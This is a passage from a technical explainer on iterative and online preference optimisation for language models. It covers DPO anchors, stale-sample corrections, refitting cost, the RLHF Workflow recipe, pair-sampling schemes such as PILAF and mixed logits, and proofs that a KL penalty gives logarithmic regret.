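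Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed anchor with resets on school and competition mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, three rounds and β = 0.1. The starting model solved 77.5% of problems in the GSM8K test set and 46.1% in the harder MATH set. Training raised these scores to 79.9% and 48.0% with a fixed anchor, and to 83.9% and 51.2% with resets. Trusting the reward is less risky here because the judge checks the final answer, but lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 with resets still reduced the final scores. The first round brought the largest gain, but the responses soon became too similar to teach the model much. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that resets helped in mathematics. Without them, the model's responses sometimes became very short and its performance dropped.

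A fixed anchor also has advantages. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stronger regularisation reduces overfitting and the loss of skills outside the training task. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated DPO would exaggerate personality traits in a small model. Neither of the two traits tested grew stronger from cycle to cycle when each cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the anchor.

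### Batches, old labels and stale responses

Updating a large model after every label would be very slow, so rounds are large in practice. Dong and colleagues use 20,000 prompts per round, and Xiong and colleagues get 15,000 to 20,000 usable pairs per round. Within a round, each gradient step uses a few dozen to a few hundred pairs.

In the theory, each round trains on every label collected so far, but not all recipes do this. Dong and colleagues accumulate labels, while *LegalDrill* (2026), a method for training small models in legal reasoning, describes iterative DPO that trains each round only on the newest pairs. *SVSR* (2026), on models that reason about images, uses a buffer of limited size from which it can drop outdated pairs. The anchor determines how discarded labels can still affect the result. If the anchor is the latest policy, they affect the result through that policy. If the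 anchor is π0 and training uses only new labels, the exact minimum would not depend on the old ones, so they affect the result only because training starts from the latest weights and stops before it reaches the minimum.

In a large round, the policy also changes as it trains, so it learns from stale responses, which an earlier version of itself generated. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) accepts some staleness to save time. Software built for generating text was 12 times as fast at it as a popular training library, so they ran generation and training simultaneously on separate processors, always training on slightly old responses. To measure the effect of staleness, they had a 410-million-parameter model learn to summarise Reddit posts, generating N batches at a time before training on them in turn. PPO did about as well with N = 2 as with N = 1 but got worse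 at higher N. Online DPO was the most robust method and the only one that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Stale data harmed larger policies less, but larger reward models did not help. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster asynchronously and did equally well when GPT-4 judged the results.

This is partly because the probability of a label, given the two responses, is the same whichever policy wrote them. A stale pair is therefore still valid data for DPO, though it may concern responses that the policy no longer produces. A policy gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current policy's responses, and correcting it for stale ones means weighting each response by π_θ(a|x)/π_old(a|x). These weights vary widely for long responses. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more probable, the weight is 52, and if each has become 2% less probable, it is 0.018. *Stable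 Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few responses then dominate each update. Its method tracks the effective sample size, usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, and lowers the learning rate when it drops. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO on mathematics problems did as well with s = 100 as with s = 1 (58.9% and 58.7% on a 500-problem test). On open-ended prompts, s = 5 and s = 10 came close to fully online training, but s = 100 was too unstable. A full pass through the open-ended prompts took 32 updates, so with s = 100 the model would have trained on the same stale responses about three times.

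### The cost of refitting

A full refit after each new label takes a lot of computation, because the refit in round t makes several passes over all t labels collected so far. With 60,000 labels, even one pass per refit adds up to 1.8 billion label evaluations. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) puts the total computation for T rounds of refitting at order T² log T and presents a one-pass method that reduces it to order T.

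They build on an earlier rule that keeps a summary of the old labels instead of the labels themselves:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ_t(θ) + (1/(2α)) · (θ − θ_t)ᵀ H_t (θ − θ_t).

Here ℓ_t is the logistic loss on the newest label, and the matrix H_t adds up the curvature of the losses on earlier labels. In directions of θ where those labels were informative, the curvature is high and the new label can move θ only slightly. Solving the problem exactly still takes repeated steps for each label, so Li and colleagues replace ℓ_t with a simpler approximation that can be solved directly. The time per label and the memory then stay constant as labels accumulate.

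This doesn't sacrifice statistical accuracy. Their regret bound is of order d√(κT), where d is the number of features and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve. An earlier method with full refits had dκ√T. For reward gaps of up to 5, κ is about 150, so the new bound is some 12 times smaller. (Neither bound includes the KL penalty, so they are not comparable with the log T result of Wu and colleagues.)

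The method requires a reward that is linear in fixed features, such as the outputs of a frozen language model's last hidden layer. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but for all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter network it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹. The method reduces the computation needed to fit the reward but does not speed up training the policy. For whole networks, the common shortcut is to continue from the previous round's weights. Dong and colleagues found that this halved their training time compared with restarting from π0, with no loss in performance.

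### RLHF Workflow, a complete recipe

*RLHF Workflow*, from May 2024, is a useful historical example because Dong and colleagues published the data, models, code and settings. They obtained π0 by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters for one pass on public instruction datasets. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model as the judge, using a broad collection of public preference data. They also trained a model that reads two responses together and predicts the winner. This second model judged reasoning more accurately (94.7% correct against 86.4%), but they chose the reward model because it can rank n responses with n evaluations and makes it easy to penalise length.

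The loop had three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts:

1. Generate 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, which gives less varied text. (The paper elsewhere mentions 8 responses.)
2. Score them with the reward model and pair the best with the worst, dropping pairs of identical responses.
3. Run DPO for two passes with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 128 pairs per step, starting from the previous round's weights and with π0 as the anchor.

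The policy generated 960,000 responses in total, of which at most 120,000 were used in training pairs. No person labelled anything during the loop.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, after supervised fine-tuning | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds of iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

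All three benchmarks use a language model to grade conversations. On tests with fixed answers, the changes were mostly small. The grade-school mathematics score rose from 74.2% to 80.7%, and the score on one of two programming tests fell from 62.3% to 60.8%. The conversation scores should be read with caution because the responses had become much longer. When Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every character, the average length fell by 42%, the AlpacaEval score rose to 38.1 and the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1. They also report that they could have raised the AlpacaEval score to almost 45, but with a large drop on the academic tests.

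### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Later recipes use more kinds of judge. Lanchantin and colleagues use a reward model for open-ended requests and an automatic checker for mathematics. For each mathematics problem, they pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skip the problem if the answers are all correct or all wrong. Training on open-ended requests alone reduced their Llama 3.1 model's score on the 500-problem mathematics test from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task instead raised it to 57.3%, and gave slightly better results on conversation than training on requests alone. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its labels from the model's own judgements. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses another language model as the annotator and a separate one for evaluation. *SVSR* uses a stronger teacher model to help produce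 the pairs and may add a few selected by hand.

Papers disagree about whether to add a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* adds one and reports better results than plain DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit. Xiong and colleagues had already found that such a term lowered their GSM8K score from 83.9% to 81.7% but helped when the starting model had had very little supervised fine-tuning, which may explain part of the disagreement. Papers also differ on the anchor. *SVSR*, *Random Is Hard to Beat* and the sycophancy paper all keep it fixed, while Lanchantin and colleagues reset it in some runs.

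The larger change is in how developers organise the computation. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) surveys asynchronous systems, including some that pause unfinished responses and resume them later, so that one response can contain text from several versions of the policy. Much of this work uses policy gradients and focuses on limiting the harm from training on stale responses. *GAC* (2026) reports an average of 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on responses 16 updates old, against 53.8% with fresh ones. Competing corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower, and uncorrected GRPO collapsed when responses were 32 updates old. *COPC* (2026) remained stable with responses 64 updates old, with steps about 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO. These results are for reasoning and search tasks, and training on noisy preference labels could behave differently.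 *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* includes preference tuning among its tasks. It trains on stored responses with an objective designed for stale data, and reports speed-ups of four times or more over methods that include online DPO.

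## Which policies should supply the two responses?

The theoretical loop samples one response from the learned policy and the other from π0, while most practical recipes sample both from the learned policy. Both approaches give valid labels, but the choice determines which pairs the judge labels, and therefore which reward gaps the fit estimates accurately.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Any policy π implies a reward for each response, R_π(a) = β log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)), which is the quantity that DPO fits. For a single prompt, the error in an implied reward gap is

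δ(a,b) = [r(a) − r(b)] − [R_π(a) − R_π(b)].

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that

J(π*) − J(π) = E[δ(a,b)] − β · KL(π* ‖ π),

where the average takes a from π* and b from π. The KL term is never negative, so a policy falls short of the optimum by at most its average error on these pairs. The gaps that matter are therefore those between responses the learned policy produces and responses the best policy would produce.

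Some pairs reveal their gap much better than others. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, give a formula for this. If n labels come from a fixed sampler and n is large, the errors in the fitted parameters have a covariance matrix close to Σ⁻¹/n, where

Σ = E[p(1 − p) · g gᵀ].

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response, and g is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the parameters. The larger Σ is in a direction, the more accurately the labels determine the parameters in that direction.

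The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label and equals the slope σ′ of the logistic curve at the reward gap. It is 0.25 for two equally good responses, 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. With the same g, one label on a pair of equally good responses gives as much information as about 38 labels on a pair with a gap of 5.

The factor g instead favors pairs whose gradients differ. Two paraphrases of one answer are an even match, but their gradients are nearly equal, so the label provides almost no information. The most informative pair is often uneven. Suppose the only unknown is how much the judge values one quality, such as conciseness, and the two responses differ only in that quality. Then g is proportional to the reward gap z, and the information in a label is proportional to z² · p(1 − p). This peaks at z = 2.4, where the better response wins 92%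 of the time. A gap of 0.5 gives 13% of the peak, and a gap of 5 gives 38%.

### Five samplers compared

The three-response example lets us compare the choices of policies directly. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, π0 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and β is 0.5. For small errors, the shortfall J(π*) − J(π) equals 1/(2β) times the variance of the reward error over responses drawn from π*. With the formula for Σ, this gives the expected shortfall after n labels, for large n and a learned policy that is already close to π*. In the last column, pairs of identical responses are discarded before labelling, which is closer to the situation with long texts.

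| Source of the two responses | Gaps the labels measure well | When labels carry little information | Generation cost per pair | Shortfall | Without identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from π0 | Between common reference responses | When the best responses are rare under π0 | 2, all possible in advance | 7.8/n | 4.2/n |
| Both from the learned policy | Between responses it now produces | When it has narrowed to near-copies | 2 | 4.5/n | 3.0/n |
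| One from each | Between new responses and reference ones | When the learned policy almost always wins | 2, half possible in advance | 4.7/n | 3.2/n |
| Best and worst of 8 from the learned policy | Between the extremes | When the gap is so wide that the result is certain | 8 | 10.2/n | 10.2/n |
| Interpolated between the two policies (PILAF) | Between responses the learned policy favours and ones it favours less | When the learned policy is still close to π0 and has narrow output | about 3 | 4.3/n | 3.0/n |

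Sampling both responses from π0 is the easiest to organise, since the developer can generate and label everything before training. It needs about 1.7 times as many labels as sampling both from the learned policy, because only 18% of its pairs compare C with another response. This increase is modest because C has a 10% chance under π0. It would be far larger if that chance were 1 in 10,000.

When both responses come from the learned policy, the labels concentrate on the responses it currently produces. These tend to have similar rewards, which keeps p(1 − p) high. But training makes the policy's responses less varied. If it gives one response to a prompt 95% of the time, at least 90% of the pairs for that prompt are identical. Responses that the policy stops producing also get no more labels, even if it stopped producing them because of a few unlucky labels.

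Selecting the best and worst of n responses deliberately widens the gap between their rewards. If the rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average, the best and worst of 8 by 2.8, and the best and worst of 16 by 3.5. A gap of 2.8 is close to ideal for learning how much weight the judge puts on a single quality. If the standard deviation is 3, however, the average gap for 8 responses is 8.5, and the judge's choice is almost certain in advance. In the three-response example, this sampler does worst, even with a perfect ranking, because 89% of its labels compare A with C and only about 11% involve B. A neural network can partly learn about the middle response from other comparisons because responses share features, but the table in this example has no shared features.

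The number of annotations needed for each pair depends on who ranks the candidates. Feng and colleagues count 8 annotations for one pair chosen from 8 responses, because the judge scores every candidate. With human judges, a developer can instead rank the candidates by the policy's implied reward and ask a person to compare only the top and bottom ones. Responses whose implied reward is too high also tend to rank at the top, so the person can correct the error.

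Other schemes pick a second policy whose responses are as uncertain as possible relative to the first, use a geometric mixture of the two policies (as in Nash-MD), or choose response pairs using the statistical theory of optimal design.

### The case for one response from each policy

When the second response comes from π0, the baseline stays fixed. Labels from rounds 3 and 300 both measure how much better a response is than a typical reference response, so they can be fitted on one scale directly. If both responses come from the learned policy, the baseline shifts as the policy improves, and new responses can be related to old ones only through a chain of comparisons, each of which adds error.

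Suppose the learned policy's responses become 2 units better than those of π0 over five rounds. A chain of five comparisons, each covering a gap of 0.4 units with a fifth of the n labels, estimates the total gap with a variance of 104/n. Using all n labels to compare the newest responses directly with reference responses gives a variance of 9.5/n, so the chain needs about eleven times as many labels for the same accuracy.

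The loop needs this gap to determine how much probability to move from reference responses to new ones. The gap's accuracy matters most when β is large enough that the best policy still produces some of the reference responses. If the best policy almost never produces them, an error in the gap has little effect.

The reference policy is also fixed, so the developer can generate its responses in advance, and they never become stale. It keeps supplying responses that the learned policy has wrongly stopped producing.

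### The case against

The result reverses when the learned policy is much better than π0. If the total gap is 5 rather than 2, the chain with five equal links has a variance of 127/n and the direct comparison has a variance of 150/n, so comparing with a fixed point is less precise even for the gap it measures most directly.

By then, it is usually more useful to find out which of the learned policy's own responses is better. Suppose two of them, G and H, have rewards 5 and 5.5 units above a reference response. If the judge compares G with H, H wins 62% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.235, and the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.25 after 68 labels. If half the labels instead compare G with the reference response and half compare H with it, G wins 99.3% of the time and H wins 99.6%. The values of p(1 − p) fall to 0.0066 and 0.0041, and the same accuracy takes about 12,700 labels, or 187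 times as many.

If G and H are only 1 and 1.5 units above the reference response, the indirect route takes 5.5 times as many labels as comparing them directly. A factor of 4 comes from estimating two gaps instead of one, each with half the labels. The rest comes from the comparisons with the reference being more lopsided.

These numbers support Chen and colleagues' objection to comparing with the reference policy. The objection is weak under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues, who limit the rewards so that p(1 − p) is at least 0.197. They also ran a simulation with a general preference model and six possible responses, taking the second response from π0, from the learned policy, or from the best of three responses sampled from the learned policy. Regret grew at nearly the same rate with all three and was slightly higher with π0. But they set β to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy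 in the simulation could make a response more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as π0 does, so the sources of the second response were never very different. With β = 0.1, the limit would be about 22,000 times.

Sampling one response from the learned policy and one from the reference policy is a good choice early in training, when the two policies are close, or throughout training if a large β keeps them close. It becomes wasteful once the learned policy wins almost every comparison.

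### Mixing samplers to cancel the first-order error

Shi and colleagues instead study how the sampler affects the number of gradient steps DPO needs. They assume the developer knows the exact gradient, averaged over all pairs and all possible labels. They also assume a tabular policy, in which each of K responses has its own adjustable log-weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, training starts from π0, and the step size is 1/(β²K).

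With both responses drawn uniformly from all K, one step changes the implied reward of response a to

R(a) + (4/K) · Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − σ(R(a) − R(b))], summed over b.

The bracket is the difference between the true win probability and the predicted one. For small errors it is about σ′ · δ(a,b), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve at the implied gap. The step would remove the whole error if 4σ′ were 1 for every pair. But 4σ′ is 1 only for an even match and falls to 0.79 for a gap of 1, so pairs with wide gaps keep part of their error at every step.

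For this sampler, the error on every pair after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which is called linear convergence. A lower bound shows that uniform sampling cannot guarantee faster than linear convergence. With three responses whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, the largest error shrinks no faster than γ^T for some constant γ, from any inexact starting point close enough to the solution and for every step size up to twice the one above.

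The remedy is to draw pairs in proportion to 1/σ′. The bracket then contributes σ′ · δ(a,b)/σ′, or just δ(a,b), apart from terms of order δ². Write e(a) = r(a) − R(a) for the error on one response and ē for its average over all K, so that δ(a,b) = e(a) − e(b). The step changes R(a) to

R(a) + (1/K) · Σ [e(a) − e(b)] = R(a) + e(a) − ē = r(a) − ē.

Every implied reward now equals the true reward minus the same constant, up to neglected terms of the order of the squared error. The constant has no effect on the policy.

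A mixture of two samplers produces the required weights because

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

Uniform pairs supply the constant 2. The exponentials come from pairs in which one response has a probability proportional to e^R and the other to e^(−R), so one tends to have a high implied reward and the other a low one. The theory also fixes the proportions of the mixture. Its error after T steps is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence: the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. To guarantee an error below one in a million, uniform sampling needs 27 steps and the mixture needs 5. (A version that uses the true rewards in place of R has the bound 0.5^(2^T − 1), but a developer who knew the true rewards would not need the labels.)

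In the three-response example, the largest error starts at 1. Uniform sampling reduces it to 0.057, 0.0088 and 0.0014 over three steps. The mixture reduces it to 0.057, 0.00055 and 0.00000005. The first step is the same for both because all the implied rewards are still zero.

The formula also shows how sampling one response from each policy relates to this mixture. The chance of drawing a and b in either order is

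π(a)π0(b) + π0(a)π(b) = G(a)G(b) · (e^(z/2β) + e^(−z/2β)),

where z is the implied reward gap and G(a) = √(π(a)π0(a)). For β = 0.5, these are exactly the exponential weights that the mixture needs, with G in place of the uniform distribution. For smaller β, the sampler leans far too heavily on lopsided pairs. With β = 0.1, it favours a pair with an implied gap of 1 over an even match by a factor of 74, whereas 1/σ′ calls for 1.27.

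### What exact gradients and tables leave out

An exact gradient requires the true win probability of every pair, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. The theorems therefore describe convergence in terms of optimisation steps, but labels cost most developers more. With exact gradients, a developer could get the same quadratic rate from uniformly sampled pairs by multiplying each pair's loss by 1/σ′.

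Shi and colleagues allow for random noise in the gradient. If the noise scale s is below 1/576, both mixtures reach a typical error of at most 14s after about log(1/s) steps, although the practical one must also reject some pairs whose implied gap exceeds 1. They give no corresponding lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so they have not proved that the mixtures do better in that setting.

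The table removes the coverage problem. Uniform sampling tries every response equally often, which is easy with three responses but impractical with all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. A table also has no shared parameters, so a label about one response affects the reward of another only through comparisons. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis neglects exploration and suggest rewards that are linear in known features as a next step.

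### Experiments with mixed logits

For real models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the learned policy, π. Some pairs come entirely from π. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) · π0^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) · π0^(1/2). The first distribution is further from π0 than π is, and the second is halfway between π and π0. To sample from them, the software adds the two models' logits (their scores for each possible next token), weighted by the exponents above. Doing this token by token only approximates the distributions over whole responses.

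The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on Safe-RLHF prompts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a general set called Iterative-Prompt. Each training run had three rounds on 10,000 prompts. The figures are win rates against the reference policy on 2,000 test prompts, averaged over three seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
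|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from π0 | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the learned policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Mixed logits | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points are over vanilla DPO, which takes both responses from π0. Most of this improvement comes from using the learned policy at all. The gains over sampling both responses from the learned policy are 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain is well within the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.9 points). The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and there was no test on public benchmarks.

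The experiments also test the theory only loosely. The paper's formula calculates the share of exponential pairs from the assumed range of rewards, which gives 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for Iterative-Prompt. The reported shares are 70% and 100%, which look as if they had been swapped. The Iterative-Prompt experiment therefore used only exponential pairs, with no mixture. In the paper's simulations with 20 possible responses, the exponential pairs mattered more than the uniform ones but did not give a stable advantage by themselves.

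The results for sampling one response from each policy partly test the objection to it. On Iterative-Prompt, this sampler was clearly ahead after round 2 but behind after round 3. By the start of round 3, its learned policy's average reward was 2.8 units above that of π0, which on the scale used for the labels means a win probability of 94% and a p(1 − p) of only 0.053. These results fit the objection, but on Safe-RLHF the gap was about 3.0 on the corresponding scale, and the sampler still performed about as well as sampling both responses from the learned policy.

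### PILAF

PILAF, short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback, rests on the same cancellation. Feng and colleagues define two policies on either side of the current one:

π⁺(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · exp(R_π(x,a)) and π⁻(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) · exp(−R_π(x,a)).

Since R_π is β log(π/π0), these are proportional to π^(1+β) · π0^(−β) and π^(1−β) · π0^β. The policy π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and π⁻ partly undoes it. In half of the rounds, PILAF draws one response from each of them. In the other half, it draws both from π. (The theoretical version calculates the exact split for each prompt, along with a weight for its labels, but this requires sums over all possible responses.)

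In the three-response example at the optimum, π is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), π⁺ is (0.15, 0.34, 0.51) and π⁻ is (0.44, 0.36, 0.20). With β = 0.5, PILAF uses the same distributions as Shi's mixed logits. At the more usual β = 0.1, PILAF's distributions stay much closer to π. If training has made a token 100 times as probable as under π0, PILAF's π⁺ raises its weight by a further factor of 1.6, while Shi's distribution raises it by a factor of 10.

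Feng and colleagues call the scheme optimal in two senses. One concerns the direction of a training step. Ordinarily, the gradient of the DPO loss does not point in the direction that raises J fastest, because the loss compares win probabilities and J depends on rewards. With the theoretical version of PILAF, the weights of 1/σ′ remove the distortion, and

∇L = −c · ∇J + terms of second order in the error,

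where c is a positive constant. A step that reduces the loss is then approximately a step of steepest ascent on the true objective.

The other sense is statistical. Near the optimum, J is much more sensitive to errors in some parameter directions than in others. PILAF's labels are most informative in the directions where J is most sensitive, because its Σ is proportional to the curvature of J. With d parameters and n labels, the shortfall is of order d/n with high probability, whatever the true rewards are.

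Neither result rules out another sampler that needs fewer labels. In the three-response example, PILAF has a small advantage over sampling both responses from the learned policy (4.3/n against 4.5/n), almost entirely because it draws fewer identical pairs. The advantage disappears when both samplers discard identical pairs.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used the result as π0. A reward model of the same size judged the response pairs. All runs used β = 0.1. In the iterative setting, the reward model labelled a whole round of pairs at once, and the comparison covered the second round. In the online setting, it labelled new pairs at every step. Because people can only compare responses, the best-and-worst-of-8 sampler ranked its candidates by the policy's implied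 reward.

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the learned policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from each, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

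(For one from each in the online setting, the paper prints J as −8.96, but its own reward and KL figures give −8.07.)

PILAF has the highest reward and the highest J in both settings. In the online setting, sampling both responses from the learned policy nearly matched PILAF's reward, but the trained policy moved further from π0. The margins are hard to judge because the paper gives one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs. The runs that sampled one response from each policy also used a modified loss from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that encourages exploration, so their results don't isolate the effect of the sampler.

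The paper also claims savings of over 40% in annotation and computation, because PILAF reached the other methods' final reward in about 40% fewer training steps in the iterative setting. This does not show that PILAF needs fewer labels, because the judge had labelled every pair before training began, and training went through the data twice. After 60% of the steps, the model had already seen every label once. Generation also takes 50% more computation per pair, since π⁺ and π⁻ each need both models to run for every token.

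Another online test started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. PILAF reached a J of −6.19, compared with −7.28 for best and worst of 8, −7.82 for one from each and −7.93 for both from the learned policy. This is PILAF's largest lead over the runner-up. A better choice of pairs should help most in this situation, because the policy's own responses are a poor guide to what it still has to learn. Feng and colleagues did not compare PILAF with Shi's mixed logits, which they said have more settings to tune.

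## Why can the loop learn quickly without an exploration bonus?

A learner that always picks the option with the highest estimated value can get stuck. If it tries a good option once, gets an unusually poor result and never tries it again, no later data corrects the estimate. Theorists usually prevent this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of uncertain options. The loop that Wu and colleagues analyse has no bonus, yet its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This is because the KL penalty ensures that small errors in the fitted reward add very little regret, and that the learned policy keeps giving some probability to every response that π0 produces.

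### The cost of an error in the reward

For any policy π, the derivation of π* already gave the gap to the optimum, averaged over prompts:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Now suppose the fitted reward is R = r + h, where h(a) is the error on response a, and the learned policy π_R is the exact optimum for R. Take one prompt at a time. Both policies reweight π0, so π_R is also a reweighting of π*:

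π_R(a) = π*(a) · exp(h(a)/β) / E_π*[exp(h/β)].

Taking the logarithm of π_R/π* and averaging over π_R gives the KL divergence, and therefore the gap:

J(π*) − J(π_R) = E_πR[h] − β log E_π*[exp(h/β)].

To see how large this is, let the error grow gradually. Write π_s for the best policy under the reward r + s·h, with s going from 0 to 1. The gap at s is

g(s) = s · E_πs[h] − β log E_π*[exp(s·h/β)].

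The derivative of the last term is −E_πs[h], which cancels part of the derivative of the first. What remains is s times the rate at which E_πs[h] changes, and that rate is the variance of h under π_s divided by β. So g′(s) = s · Var_πs(h)/β, and

J(π*) − J(π_R) = (1/β) · ∫ s · Var_πs(h) ds, integrated from s = 0 to s = 1.

This formula is exact. When h is small, π_s stays close to π* for all s from 0 to 1, and since the integral of s over that range is 1/2, the gap is about Var_π*(h)/(2β). The gap depends on the variance of h because adding the same error to every response leaves the policy unchanged. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) derives a similar variance formula from the mean value theorem, but its resulting bound is twice as large.

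The gap is therefore quadratic in the error. In the three-response example, the errors in the fitted reward after 65 labels were 0.3 on B and −0.6 on C, and the gap was 0.101. After 200 more labels, the errors were 0.07 and −0.14, a little under a quarter as large, but the gap was less than a tenth as large. Like any smooth function, the objective is flat near its maximum. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the fitted reward, so a small error in the reward keeps the policy near that maximum.

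### From squared errors to log T

Statistical errors usually shrink like 1/√t after t labels, so their squares shrink like 1/t. If the gap in round t is c/t for some constant c, the regret over T rounds is c · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is about c · (log T + 0.58).

Without the KL penalty, the best policy always returns the response with the highest reward, and a small error in estimating rewards can change which response is chosen. Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 1/√T. No method can reliably tell which is better within T rounds, so any method may return the worse one in a sizeable share of them, adding 1/√T to the regret each time, for a total of order √T. With the penalty, the best policy divides its probability between the two responses almost as π0 does, and confusing them adds only about 1/T to the regret per round. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the sum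 of 1/t over rounds t = 1 to T is 14.4.

For some years, proofs did not capture this difference. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that earlier proofs dropped the penalty terms when bounding the gap. The resulting bounds summed errors rather than squared errors, so they grew as √T even for algorithms whose true regret was lower.

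The first proof of the faster rate came in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024). It also shows when the penalty helps. For small ε and β below 1/4, some problems require a number of labels of order

log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The first term is the smaller one only if ε is below β. A developer who uses β = 0.01 and wants a gap of 0.05 would therefore gain nothing from the penalty in this worst case.

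### No response disappears

A quadratic cost would not help if the loop stopped collecting information about some response. Wu and colleagues rule this out with a short lemma. If R takes values from 0 to 1, the best policy for R satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_R(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

for every prompt and response. The ratio equals exp(R(x,a)/β)/Z(x). The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and Z(x) is an average of such numerators over responses from π0, so it lies in the same range. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible Z gives the lower limit, and the reverse gives the upper one.

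In the three-response example, β is 0.5 and the limits are about 0.14 and 7.4. The worst possible fit for C gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. Even then, the learned policy produces C in 1.5% of rounds. Without a penalty, the same fit would give C a probability of zero, and a loop that sampled only from the learned policy would never sample it again.

The lemma also implies that the coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio π*(a|x)/μ(a|x), is at most exp(1/β) for responses drawn from π0.

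### What a reference response in every pair provides

The labels measure errors on pairs, whereas the gap depends on the variance of h under the policies π_s. Two inequalities connect them.

Let m be the average of h over responses from π0. The variance of h under any policy is at most its average squared distance from m, because the variance measures distance from the best possible centre. The reward r + s·h also lies between 0 and 1, so the lemma applies to π_s and

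Var_πs(h) ≤ E_πs[(h − m)²] ≤ exp(1/β) · E_π0[(h − m)²] = exp(1/β) · Var_π0(h).

So it is enough to make the variance under π0 small. In round i the judge compares a response a from the learned policy π_i with a response b from π0, and the fitted reward gap for this pair is wrong by h(a) − h(b). The two draws are independent, so

E[(h(a) − h(b))²] = Var_πi(h) + Var_π0(h) + (E_πi[h] − E_π0[h])².

Every term on the right is at least zero, so if the fit is accurate on the pairs the loop draws, Var_π0(h) must be small. The variance under every policy the loop could adopt is then small too.

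### Assembling the bound

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors of the maximum likelihood fit on the labelled pairs sum to at most about 52 · log(NT/δ) in every round up to T. The same proof works for expected squared errors, because it already averages over the judge's random answer and can also average over the random choice of the pair.

The fit used in round t rests on t − 1 labels. Averaged over those rounds, its expected squared error is at most 52 · log(NT/δ)/(t − 1), and Var_π0(h) can't exceed that average. Multiplying by exp(1/β) and by 1/(2β) gives

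J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (26/β) · exp(1/β) · log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).

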